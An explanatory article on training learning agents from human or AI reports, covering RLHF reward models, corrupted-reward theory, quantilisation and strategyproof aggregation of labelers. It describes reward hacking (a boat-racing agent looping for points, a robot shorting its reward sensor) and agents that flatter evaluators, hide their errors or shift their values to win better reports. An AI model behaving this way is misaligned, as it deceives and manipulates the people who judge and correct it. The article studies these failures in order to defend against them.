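# Learning agents rewarded on other agents' reports: how they are misled and what protects them

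## An agent whose reward comes from reports

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. In a board game or a physics simulation, the designer can write the scoring rule into the software. For many tasks, such as answering a question about a divorce helpfully or cleaning a table properly, nobody knows how to write such a rule. Developers then ask other agents, human or artificial, to judge what the learning agent did, and they compute the reward from those judgements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all trained chat models this way.

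This arrangement is vulnerable because the agent pursues whatever is judged favourably, so anyone who can influence the judgements can change what the agent pursues. Sometimes the agent can influence them itself.

### How reward changes behaviour

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the parts of reinforcement learning with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It gets a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that links the reading to the choice. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds the thermostat heats the room when it is cold and stops when it is warm, although no programmer wrote that rule.

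Policy-gradient methods, the family that Lambert covers at most length, get there by small steps. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, which fix the probability π of each action *a* in each situation *s*. After the agent has tried an action, the training program works out which change to θ would make that action more probable. It then applies the change, scaled by how good the result was:

$$\Delta\theta \propto (r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

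Here *r* is the reward and *b* is a baseline, such as the average reward of recent attempts. Suppose an agent can do A, which gives a reward of 0.8, or B, which gives 0.5, and starts out doing each half the time. Its average reward is then 0.65. A's reward is 0.15 above that average and B's is 0.15 below it, so the update makes A more probable and B less probable. After many rounds, the agent does A nearly always.

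The formula doesn't depend on where *r* came from, so a reward of 0.8 changes θ by the same amount whether it comes from a thermometer or from an agent that is lying.

### Replacing the built-in reward

Now take away the built-in reward and put people or AI systems in its place. The loop has these steps:

1. The agent acts, following its current policy.
2. Each reporter, meaning each person or AI system with a say in the reward, looks at the behaviour and sends a report. A report can be a thumbs up or down, a score from 1 to 5, or a choice between two outputs.
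3. An aggregation rule, such as a mean or a median, turns the reports into one number, the observed reward.
4. The policy update uses the observed reward as its *r*, and the agent acts again.

The agent never sees the true reward, which is the value the developers want it to pursue. It learns from the observed reward instead, and the two match when the reports are accurate. Suppose the true reward is 0.8 for action A and 0.5 for action B, and ten honest reporters give exactly these values. The observed rewards, which are the means of the reports, are then also 0.8 and 0.5, so the agent correctly learns to choose A.

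### From comparisons to a reward model

In practice, the reporters can't score everything, because a deep reinforcement learning system may need thousands of hours of experience and paying people to watch all of it would cost far too much. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues avoided this cost by training a second network, a reward model, to predict the reports. This method is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

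Their system ran three processes at the same time. The agent practised simulated robotics tasks and Atari games, and updated its policy using the reward model's predictions. The software picked pairs of one- to two-second clips from that practice and showed them to a contractor, who chose the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. The software also kept refitting the reward model to all the choices so far. Contractors typically spent three to five seconds on a pair. The agents learned most of the original tasks with at most a few hours of human time, and about an hour of it was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which had no obvious scoring rule.

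People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. For the rest, the reward was a reward model's prediction of what a person would have chosen. This makes RLHF practical, but it also means that an error in the reports on some clips affects the reward for behaviour that looks similar.

To get from choices to numbers, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a hidden score and assumes that the chance of a judge preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the scores:

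$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Elo ratings in chess use the same principle, with wins in place of preferences. If A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 0.3 and the formula gives 57%. So honest judges who waver in this way would choose A over B in about 574 of 1,000 comparisons.

Training uses the formula in reverse, looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In the example, the estimated gap is ln(574/426), or about 0.3, which is correct even though 43% of the choices went to the worse action. The method can't recover the values 0.8 and 0.5 themselves, because adding 10 to both scores leaves every probability unchanged. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, which are all the agent needs to pick an action.

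The 2017 system also allowed for careless raters by assuming that they answer at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the predicted chance that a rater picks the better clip never exceeds 95%, however much better it is. The correction doesn't help with a rater who always errs in the same direction, because it only accounts for random answers, which favor each clip equally often.

A language model's action is a whole answer to a prompt, and the reward model gives that answer a single score. According to Lambert, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, and about 31,000 in the reinforcement learning stage. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy drifts away from the model they started with. The penalty limits how far the agent can pursue a mistaken reward, but it doesn't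 correct the mistake.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the reward model as a proxy, not an absolute measure. It recommends evaluating a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to. But the held-back comparisons come from the same reporters as the training comparisons, so a reward model that has learned a mistake they all share will do well on that test. Only somebody who doesn't share the mistake could expose it, by examining the resulting behaviour.

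### AI judges

The reporter can also be an AI. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model reads two answers and a written principle, then picks the answer that fits the principle better. Training then continues as in ordinary RLHF. Much of the appeal is the lower cost. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while an AI preference costs less than a cent.

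He also offers a rule of thumb that human data is high in noise and low in bias, and AI data is the opposite. This is a practitioner's summary rather than a measurement, and some groups of people clearly have strong biases. But it fits several studies that found AI judges tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models. Asking such a judge a thousand times gives very consistent results, all with the same preference.

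### Noise averages out and bias does not

The difference is easier to see with a formula. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent whose reward comes from a group of evaluators, a set-up that they call a Social MDP. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of an agent acting in an environment.) They split each report into three parts:

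$$r^{(m)} = R^* + b_m + \epsilon^{(m)}$$

That is, evaluator *m*'s report equals the true reward, plus the evaluator's systematic bias, plus noise. The noise differs from one report to the next and averages zero. The bias can depend on the situation and the action, but repeating the report doesn't remove it.

Suppose the ten reporters are honest but imprecise, and the errors in their scores are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single reporter would rank B above A about one time in seven. The mean of ten reports would rank B above A only about once in 2,500 times, because the spread of a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of reports. The agent also repeats each action many times, which averages out more of the noise.

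Suppose instead that B is a long answer, and that every reporter honestly overrates long answers by 0.4. (Length bias is a familiar problem in RLHF.) B's mean score is now 0.9, above A's 0.8, so the agent learns B. Adding reporters doesn't help, because the mean of a thousand reports is still about 0.9 and varies less than the mean of ten, so the agent learns the wrong action more reliably. The bias is harmful because it favours one action over the other. If reporters added 0.4 to every score, A would still rank above B.

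Averaging also helps less when the reporters are not independent. If ten reporters all rely on the same faulty summary of what the agent did, their errors are correlated, and taking the mean removes very little of the error.

Ghasemi and Crowley sort evaluators by their bias. Truthful evaluators have almost none. Sycophantic ones reward whatever the agent is already inclined to do. (Here the evaluators flatter the model, though the word usually describes a model that flatters its users.) Adversarial evaluators have a bias of about −*C* times the true reward, where *C* is the strength of the bias. Such an evaluator therefore reports about (1 − *C*) times the true reward, which shrinks the gap between A and B when *C* is below 1 and reverses their order only when *C* is above 1. They also put lazy annotators who reward shortcuts in the adversarial group, which seems a loose fit, since laziness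 needn't run opposite to the truth. They propose an algorithm that weights each evaluator by how well it agrees with a few independent checks.

### Where the chain can break

Bad habits, such as favouring long answers, can bias reports without anyone intending it. There are also three places where someone or something can corrupt the process that turns behaviour into reward.

- A reporter lies. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, model a labeler who answers comparisons according to a made-up reward function instead of their own, because the resulting policy will suit them better. This is misreporting.
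- One party poses as many. An aggregation rule that counts accounts will treat fifty accounts with one owner as fifty reporters. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack.
- The agent influences the reporters. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a trained policy can change the comparisons that people make later. An answer that flatters its reader or hides its own errors may earn a better report than a better answer would, and training then makes such answers more frequent.

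In the formula, all three affect the bias, not the noise, so plain averaging does not protect against any of them.

### When the true reward moves

So far, the true reward has been fixed, with A worth 0.8 and B worth 0.5 to everyone at all times. That is a fair assumption if the reports concern whether a program runs or a sum is correct, but it is much less safe for matters of taste or politics. A moving reward is a true reward that differs between reporters, changes over time, or can change under the agent's influence.

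Honest reporters can value the same action differently. Suppose six of the ten value A at 1.0 and B at 0.3, while the other four value A at 0.5 and B at 0.8. If all ten report honestly, the means are 0.8 and 0.5, as in the original example, and the agent learns to choose A, which four reporters consider worse than B. Ghasemi and Crowley's decomposition allows only one true reward, so if 0.8 and 0.5 are treated as the true values, all ten honest reporters count as biased. Kleine Buening and colleagues give each labeler a separate reward function and have the agent maximise the average across labelers. That goal is sensible, but it reflects the designers' judgment about whose interests matter most. Someone who cared most about the worst-off reporter would choose a different goal, and no extra data could show which choice was right.

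Rewards that change over time cause problems even with a single reporter. Lambert points out that reinforcement learning was developed for fixed rewards, whereas people's preferences keep changing, possibly even during one long labelling session. If A was worth 0.8 last year and is worth 0.4 now, last year's honest reports lead the agent to the wrong action today.

The hardest case is an agent that can change what the reporters value. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a formal model in which the value of an event can depend on which reward function a person holds at the time. It argues that existing alignment techniques may systematically encourage questionable kinds of influence. Changing the reporters' values differs from deceiving them. If the agent tricks them into scoring B at 0.9 while they still value it at 0.5, their reports are false, and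 a good enough check could in principle show it. But if they really come to value B at 0.9 after months of contact with the agent, their reports are accurate. Whether the agent has served or manipulated them then depends on whether their earlier or later values should count, and that can't be determined from the reports.

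## Why the agent cannot find false rewards from the rewards alone

An agent that learns from reports would be much safer if it could identify false rewards and ignore them. It cannot do this without some assumption about how false rewards arise, even if it tries every action many times and compares all the rewards it receives. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof.

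### The corrupt-reward process

Their model, the corrupt-reward Markov decision process, adds one ingredient to the usual description of an agent in an environment. The environment has a finite set of states, and the agent's actions move it between them. Each state *s* has a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function *C* turns the true reward into the observed one:

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

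The dot marks the true reward and the hat marks the observed reward. In an honest state, *C* leaves the reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes a reward of 1 whatever the true reward is. Another example is a real agent in a boat-racing game, which circled in a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race.

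When the reward comes from reports, *C* covers everything that makes the number the agent receives differ from the true reward, including lies, shared biases and fake accounts. The model attaches rewards to states rather than actions, but this makes little difference because "has just given answer A" can count as a state. The model also leaves out noise, so a corrupt state shows the same false reward on every visit and the agent learns nothing by going back to it.

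Regret is measured in true reward. If *G* is the total true reward that a policy π can expect over *t* steps in a world μ, then

$$\text{Reg}(\mu, \pi, t) = \max_{\pi'} G(\mu, \pi', t) - G(\mu, \pi, t)$$

The agent knows which worlds are possible but not which one it is in. Its worst-case regret is the largest regret it would have in any of those worlds.

### The mirror world

Suppose that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Take any world and build its mirror image by replacing each true reward *r* with 1 − *r*. Then give the mirror world a corruption function that flips the reward back before doing whatever the old one did:

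$$\dot{R}^-(s) = 1 - \dot{R}(s), \qquad C^-_s(x) = C_s(1 - x)$$

The agent now observes the same rewards in both worlds. For instance, honest reporters who value A at 0.8 and B at 0.5 produce the same rewards as reporters who value A at 0.2 and B at 0.5 but always report one minus their true value.

The no-free-lunch theorem follows in four steps.

1. The agent observes the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. At each step its two true rewards add up to 1, which means that its totals *G* and *G*⁻ add up to *t*.
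2. Let *M* be the most true reward that any policy could collect in the original world, and *m* the least. The policy that collects least in the original world collects most in the mirror world, so the best total there is *t* − *m*.
3. The agent's regret is *M* − *G* in the original world and (*t* − *m*) − *G*⁻ in the mirror world. These add up to *M* − *m*.
4. Two numbers that add up to *M* − *m* can't both be less than half of it. So the agent's regret is at least (*M* − *m*)/2 in one of the worlds.

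The difference *M* − *m* is also the regret of the worst policy in the original world. If we choose the original world to be the one where this difference is largest, we get the theorem that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest that any policy can have.

In the example, an agent that always chooses A for 100 steps has no regret if the reporters are honest. In the mirror world, it collects 20 instead of a possible 50, so its regret is 30. An agent that chooses by coin toss has a regret of 15 in both worlds, and no policy can have a regret below 15 in both.

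With more actions, the situation is worse than the factor of one half suggests. An agent with ten actions spends at most a tenth of its time on at least one of them. In one possible world, that action is worth 1, the other nine are worth 0, and the agent observes the same rewards. The agent then loses an average of at least 0.9 per step, and choosing at random would do no worse.

Extra reporters don't help either, because ten honest reporters and ten reporters who all invert the truth can produce the same ten scores. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between the observed and the true reward. The theorem means that every defence relies on some assumption that the rewards can't confirm, even though hardly anyone believes that all reports are inverted.

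Milder corruption can cause the same problem. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) gives an example in which an agent copies an expert who appears to choose one action 70% of the time and others 30% of the time. The expert may always choose that action, with 30% of the demonstrations corrupted, or may really behave this way, with no corruption. If these two possible experts differ greatly in skill, no algorithm can be sure of learning a good policy from the demonstrations.

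*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) considers the case where people's comparisons are biased only in some situations. It takes two environments that differ only in those situations and derives a lower bound on the loss of any learner with a limited number of comparisons. An oracle that flags the biased situations lets the learner concentrate its questions there and reduce the loss to a chosen level. But the oracle is an extra source of information, much like a spot check.

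### Knowing that some rewards are false

Everitt and colleagues next make the problem far easier by assuming that at most *q* states are corrupt. The designers may also have made certain states safe, such as those in the laboratory. The paper further assumes that the agent can reach every state and stay in any state it likes, and that high rewards are common. For any δ, at most a fraction δ of the remaining, risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

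One agent in their analysis maximises observed reward. The other assigns a probability to every possible world, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes rewards, and maximises expected true reward. Because it uses observed reward only as evidence of the true reward, it will avoid a state whose high reward is probably false.

Even so, both agents can have nearly the largest possible regret when only two states are corrupt. With *n* risky states, the average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/*n*.

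Suppose ten states show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. After visiting them all, the Bayesian agent settles on the state with the highest expected true reward, say the one that shows 1.0. But that state might really be worth 0.1, and the state showing 0.1 might really be worth 1.0. Even if only these two are corrupt, the agent observes the same numbers, so it settles on the same state and loses 0.9 at every step. With a thousand states showing rewards from 0.001 to 1.0, it would lose 0.999 at every step.

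A more suspicious agent might settle on the state showing 0.9, but a similar swap would make that state nearly worthless instead. The argument applies to every agent except those whose starting probabilities make no single state look best.

This is a worst-case result, and its importance depends on where the corruption comes from. If the world were drawn at random from the agent's starting probabilities, no agent would do better on average than the Bayesian one. The danger is corruption that falls on the agent's preferred state more often than it would by chance. A reporter who wants to steer the agent has good reason to corrupt the reward there. This can also happen without an adversary, because an agent that searches for high observed reward will tend to find the errors that inflate it.

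The agent in this model learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so nothing it observes elsewhere can contradict a false reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if it sees each one from enough different states, which is a reason to combine many reports. Intermittent corruption is also easier to deal with. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) assumes that only a fraction of the observations of each state and action are corrupt, so the uncorrupted ones can outweigh them. It modifies Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, and the modified algorithm keeps the guarantees it would have without corruption if the true rewards have no noise.

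Some assumptions also let a program find the corrupt states directly. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that true rewards vary smoothly and false ones stick out. The designer supplies a distance between states, and the true rewards of two states never differ by more than that distance. The program looks for pairs that break this rule and marks the states with the worst violations as corrupt, until none remain among the unmarked states. It then replaces each marked reward with the lowest value consistent with the unmarked states.

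One test used a five-by-five grid where the goal was worth 10 and two corners showed 11 but were worth only 6. A corner showing 11 was one step from a square showing 7, and a gap of 4 was much too large for squares that close. An ordinary agent went straight to a corner and averaged a true reward of 48. With detection, the agent averaged 64, as much as an agent that could see the true rewards, though it took about 1.8 times as many episodes to get there. The method works because the distance between squares provides information about the true reward that isn't in the observed rewards. It would not catch a bias that grows gradually, such as a bonus that increases with the length of an answer, because that creates no sudden jumps in reward.

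### Better learning, larger losses

An agent that can't identify the false rewards would lose less if it also learned badly from them. Take again the reporters who overrate long answers, and so score B at 0.9 instead of 0.5, above A's 0.8. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that any algorithm that learns well from such scores loses true reward at a constant rate. Let Δ be the true reward lost whenever the agent takes the action the reports favour instead of the best one. Here Δ is 0.3. Then after *T* steps

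$$\text{Regret}_{\text{true}}(T) \geq T\Delta - O\!\left(\sqrt{T \ln T}\right)$$

The last term grows more slowly than *T*, so it matters less and less. The proof is short.

1. For an algorithm that learns well, regret measured in observed reward grows no faster than about √(*T* ln *T*). Standard algorithms for choosing repeatedly among a few options achieve this.
2. Each time the agent takes any action other than the one the reports favour, it loses at least some fixed amount of observed reward, here 0.1. So it can't do this more than about √(*T* ln *T*) times, multiplied by a constant.
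3. On all the other steps, it takes the favoured action and loses Δ of true reward.

Suppose an agent has an observed regret of 50 after 10,000 steps. It has chosen A 500 times and B 9,500 times, so it has lost 2,850 in true reward. A better learner, with an observed regret of 10, has chosen B 9,900 times and lost 2,970. An agent that ignored the reports and chose between A and B by tossing a coin would have lost about 1,500.

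The size of the reporters' error mostly affects how soon this happens. If they favoured B by only 0.01, the agent might take much longer to settle on it, but it would then lose the same 0.3 per step. Ghasemi and Crowley's simulation had ten actions and ten reporters, eight of them biased. An agent that averaged the reports lost true reward at a steady rate throughout the 5,000 steps. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) finds that, when feedback comes as comparisons, a standard algorithm can similarly incur unnecessary regret by treating every imperfect source as ideal.

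A language model can have the same problem without further training. In best-of-*n* selection, the model writes *n* answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) explains that the chosen answer scores at least as well as a single fresh answer with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), while the true regret can grow roughly with the square root of *n*. This win rate can rise while regret grows because the same flawed reward model both selects the answer and scores the comparison. Going from 9 answers to 99 raises the win rate from 90% to 99% but more than triples the lower bound on regret.

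### What caution buys

If pursuing the observed reward harder does more damage, the agent could pursue it less hard. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilisation as a way to do this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, illustrates the need for it with a program that must make money on the stock market but whose goal doesn't include avoiding a crash. A quantiliser picks at random among the options that look good, rather than taking the best-looking one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drawing an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

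In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent visits every state and lists those with an observed reward of at least δ. It then picks one of them at random and stays there. At most *q* of the *N* listed states are corrupt and may have a true reward of zero, while the rest have a true reward of at least δ. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least δ(1 − *q*/*N*).

A higher threshold makes the honest states on the list better, but it also shortens the list, so a corrupt state is more likely to be picked. Because high rewards are common by assumption, the list contains at least a fraction 1 − δ of all |*S*| states. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(*q*/|*S*|), which gives

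$$\text{average regret} \leq 1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

With one corrupt state in a thousand, the threshold is about 0.97 and the regret is at most 0.06 per step. With two corrupt states, the bound is still only about 0.09, while the Bayesian agent could lose 0.999. Randomness helps because whoever places the false rewards can't know where the agent will end up. Randomness would make no difference if the corrupt states were scattered by chance.

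The agent also has to randomise over states rather than actions. Everitt and colleagues describe a case where one action leads to an honest state and all the others lead to the same corrupt state. Common methods that randomise the choice of action nearly always end up in the corrupt state, while a quantiliser picks each state half the time. A language model has the same difficulty because it can word one flattering answer in many ways, so a random choice among highly scored wordings could easily produce that answer.

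The paper's experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles were honestly worth 0.9. The empty tiles were worth 0.1. The average true rewards after a million steps, over 100 runs, were:

| Agent | 1 goal | 2 goals | 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
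| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the false tile. The quantilisers did much better with four goals, although individual runs varied widely, as expected when each run depends on a random pick. With one goal, all three thresholds select the same two tiles, so each quantiliser should average about 0.45, yet the results range from 0.05 to 0.38. Something in the implementation beyond the definition must affect the results, and the paper doesn't explain it. The grid also breaks the assumption behind the bound, because most of its tiles are worth very little.

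Quantilisation's main weakness is its assumption that good states far outnumber corrupt ones. The assumption may hold for the boat race, where circling scored only about 20% more than winning and there are many ways to win. It fails if reporters overrate every long answer, because a large share of the highly scored answers are then corrupt. With one corrupt state in four, the bound on regret is already 0.75.

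Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilisers that imitate only the best-scoring human demonstrations. An agent that draws from the top 10% takes any given action at most ten times as often as the demonstrators did, which limits how much hidden harm it can add. This limit gives a useful guarantee if the score can overrate behaviour but can underrate it only by a bounded amount. In three simulated tasks, the quantilisers beat an agent that maximised the faulty score. They clearly beat plain imitation only in a task with a hopping robot, and only when they used the top 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task where the guarantee applied.

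Caution also reduces performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects this kind of limited optimisation as unlikely to be worthwhile, because it restricts the agent's planning everywhere, including where the reward is accurate. The loss may be smaller when the agent only chooses among ready-made answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which studies a pessimistic alternative to best-of-*n*, calculates the gain from a perfect judge, assuming that answer quality follows a bell curve. The best of 10 answers is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Stopping at 100 therefore loses rather little, even with a perfect judge.

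Quantilisation gives less protection when the true reward changes. The agent in Everitt and colleagues' version explores once, picks a state and stays there, so it would remain there even after the reporters changed their minds. They leave open what happens when the corruption changes over time or the agent can influence it. The bound also depends on the number of corrupt states, and when honest reporters disagree, that number is undefined until someone decides whose values count.

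## Reporters who misreport to steer the agent

The no-free-lunch theorem allows for any false reward, including one chosen to do the most damage. Most people who lie in their reports have a narrower aim. A labeler may want a chatbot to favour their politics, and a shop may want to rank higher in a list of recommendations. Such reporters lie only when they benefit from it, so developers can look for a rule that removes the benefit. A rule is strategyproof if no reporter can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

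### How one labeler can outweigh nine

Kleine Buening and colleagues describe every answer by a list of features φ, such as its accuracy or its length. Labeler *i* has a private weight for each feature, and their reward for action *a* in situation *s* is the weighted sum:

$$r_i(s, a) = \theta_i \cdot \phi(s, a)$$

Every labeler receives a fixed set of comparisons, and a strategic labeler answers them using made-up weights. The goal is still to maximize the average reward across labelers.

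Suppose there are ten labelers and two possible answers. Nine labelers care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 1/9. The tenth cares only about whether the answer mentions their product, with a weight of 1, and none of the ten cares about bullet points.

| Answer | Accuracy | Mentions product | Bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 |

If everyone is honest, A's total reward is 0.99 and B's is 0.1, so a method that adds up the fitted rewards picks A, and the tenth labeler gets nothing. But if the tenth labeler claims to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 1, B's apparent total rises to 0.995, just above A's, and the method picks B. The real total drops to 0.1, and all of it goes to the tenth labeler.

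These numbers are one instance of a general construction in which the real total after the lie can be as close to zero as you like. (The proof adds up the labelers' rewards, but the paper defines welfare as their average, so the loss here is 0.089, not 0.89.) The lie works because the honest labelers have mild preferences and the liar claims the strongest one allowed. If the nine had weights of 1 instead of 1/9, A would win easily. In comparison data, the liar can exaggerate just by being perfectly consistent, because the Bradley-Terry formula assigns large weights to consistent labelers.

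Changing the agent's goal doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. One existing method maximises the reward of the worst-off labeler. Suppose two labelers give two features weights of (1, 0) and (½, ½), and the agent must choose between answers with feature values of (½, ½) and (¾, 0). The method picks the first answer, which gives both labelers 0.5, because the second would give the second labeler only 0.375. If the first labeler instead claims weights of (1, −1), the first answer appears to give that labeler 0. The method then switches to the second answer, and the first labeler's real reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

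A reporter can gain by lying even to an agent that learns from nobody else. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) considers two firms that each let a learning agent decide how much to produce. Each firm tells its own agent what a unit costs to make. In one example, the true cost is ½ for both firms, and each earns 1/36 if both are honest. If one firm claims a cost of 3/8, its agent produces more, the rival's agent learns to produce less, and the lying firm earns 1/32. When both firms lie as well as they can, each claims 2/5 and earns only 1/50, less than if both had told the truth.

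### The price of a strategyproof rule

One strategyproof method is to appoint one labeler and ignore the rest, which leaves nobody with a reason to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no strategyproof method does much better than this in the worst case. With *k* labelers, such a method can end up with only 1/*k* of the best possible average reward, even with unlimited data.

The proof turns a training method into a voting rule.

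1. Take any election with *k* voters and at least three candidates. Make each voter a labeler and each candidate an action with a feature of its own, so that a labeler can value every action separately.
2. Give each labeler a reward of 1 for their favourite, slightly less than 1 for their second choice and almost nothing for the others, keeping the order of their ranking.
3. Let the action that the training method picks win the election. If no labeler can gain by lying to the training method, no voter can gain by lying in the election.
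4. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers every voting rule that can elect at least three different candidates. If such a rule is strategyproof, it must be a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter always gets their favourite.

So the training method either always picks one particular labeler's favorite action or chooses from at most two fixed actions, whatever the labelers report. Suppose there are ten labelers and the method follows labeler 1, who values A at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The method picks A, for a total value of 1, when B would have given 9.99. A method limited to two actions does badly whenever all the labelers consider both of them worthless.

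Picking a labeler at random and following their choice is also strategyproof, and would usually select B in that example. But it does badly when each of the ten labelers has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The shared choice has a total value of 9.9, but the lottery never picks it. A later version of the theorem, also by Gibbard, shows that every strategyproof rule that uses chance is a mixture of dictatorships and rules limited to two options, so no other strategyproof lottery avoids the problem.

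This is a worst case over all possible sets of preferences. Labelers who mostly agree would lose little under a lottery. The theorem also applies only to methods that have to handle every possible set of preferences and actions, so a method that relies on some structure in the problem can do better.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that they call the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). It has five steps.

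1. For each labeler separately, find the weights that make that labeler's choices most probable.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the region of weights that the data can't rule out. With *n* comparisons and *d* features, its width shrinks roughly as √(*d*/*n*).
3. Pick one set of weights from each labeler's region and take the median for each feature. Repeating this for every possible combination gives a set of possible medians.
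4. Score each policy by its expected reward under the least favourable of these medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Nine labelers give the bullet-point feature a weight of 0 and one falsely gives it 1, so the median is 0 and the lie has no effect. The pessimism in step 4 guards against policies that look good only because there is little data about them.

Taking the median weight for each feature is not enough to stop labelers from lying, however. Suppose three labelers give detail and brevity weights of (1, 0.4), (0.6, 0) and (0.6, 1). Answer A has feature values of (0.5, 0.5) and answer B has (0.75, 0). The median weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so A scores 0.5, B scores 0.45 and the method picks A. The first labeler prefers B, which is worth 0.75 to them against 0.7 for A. If this labeler falsely reports a weight of 0 for brevity, the median for brevity drops to 0 and the method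 picks B.

To exclude such cases, the paper assumes that policies can set the average level of each feature independently, so the achievable combinations form a box. The best policy then pushes each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. Only the sign of the median matters, so the labelers are in effect taking a separate majority vote on whether to maximize or minimize each feature. A labeler who wants more of a feature can't gain by voting for less, and Gibbard-Satterthwaite doesn't apply to a choice between two options.

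The box assumption is hard to believe for language models. An answer can't be both as detailed and as short as possible, or both as cautious and as direct as possible. Developers could choose features that don't conflict, but those features would also have to capture everything the labelers care about.

When the box assumption holds and the method knows everyone's reported weights exactly, it is exactly strategyproof. With real comparisons there is some room for lying, because estimation errors can flip the sign of a median. With probability at least 1 − δ, labeler *i* can gain at most

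$$\text{const} \cdot \kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Halving the possible gain therefore takes about four times as many comparisons. The factor κ measures how well labeler *i*'s comparisons cover every policy the method could choose. Standard guarantees need good coverage of only the best policy, but a lie could push the method towards any policy. Labelers can't affect κ, because it depends on which answers they see, not which they choose.

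The bound on the loss in average reward, compared with the best policy, has two parts:

$$\text{const} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{d \log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; \text{const} \cdot k\,\kappa^{*} \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here κ* measures how well the best policy is covered by the data of the labeler who covers it least. The term on the right comes from limited data and has a factor of *k*, the number of labelers, even if they all want the same thing. If the number of labelers doubles, each has to answer about four times as many comparisons to keep that term steady.

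The part on the left is the loss from using a median when the goal is an average, and it is supposed to vanish as labelers are added. The preprint's proof assumes that the median and the average converge for any population without extreme outliers, which is wrong for lopsided populations. If 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it 1, the average is 0.34 and the median is −0.1, however many labelers there are. The method would then minimise a feature that raises the average reward. A median resists exaggeration because it ignores how strongly labelers feel, so it also overrules a minority who honestly care a great deal.

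### When the judged party reports its own results

Sometimes the only source of reports is the party being judged. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses one of several suppliers. The chosen supplier earns a reward between 0 and 1 that only it can see. It hands over some of the reward, which serves as its report, and keeps the rest. Reporting is debt-free, meaning that a supplier can't hand over more than it earned. For example, an online shop can hide a sale from an advertiser but can't invent one.

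Earlier work by Braverman and colleagues showed that if the learner uses an ordinary learning algorithm to pursue the best supplier, the suppliers can settle into giving it almost nothing. They also showed that no scheme can guarantee the learner more than the second-best supplier's average, because the best supplier only has to look slightly better than its closest rival and can keep the difference.

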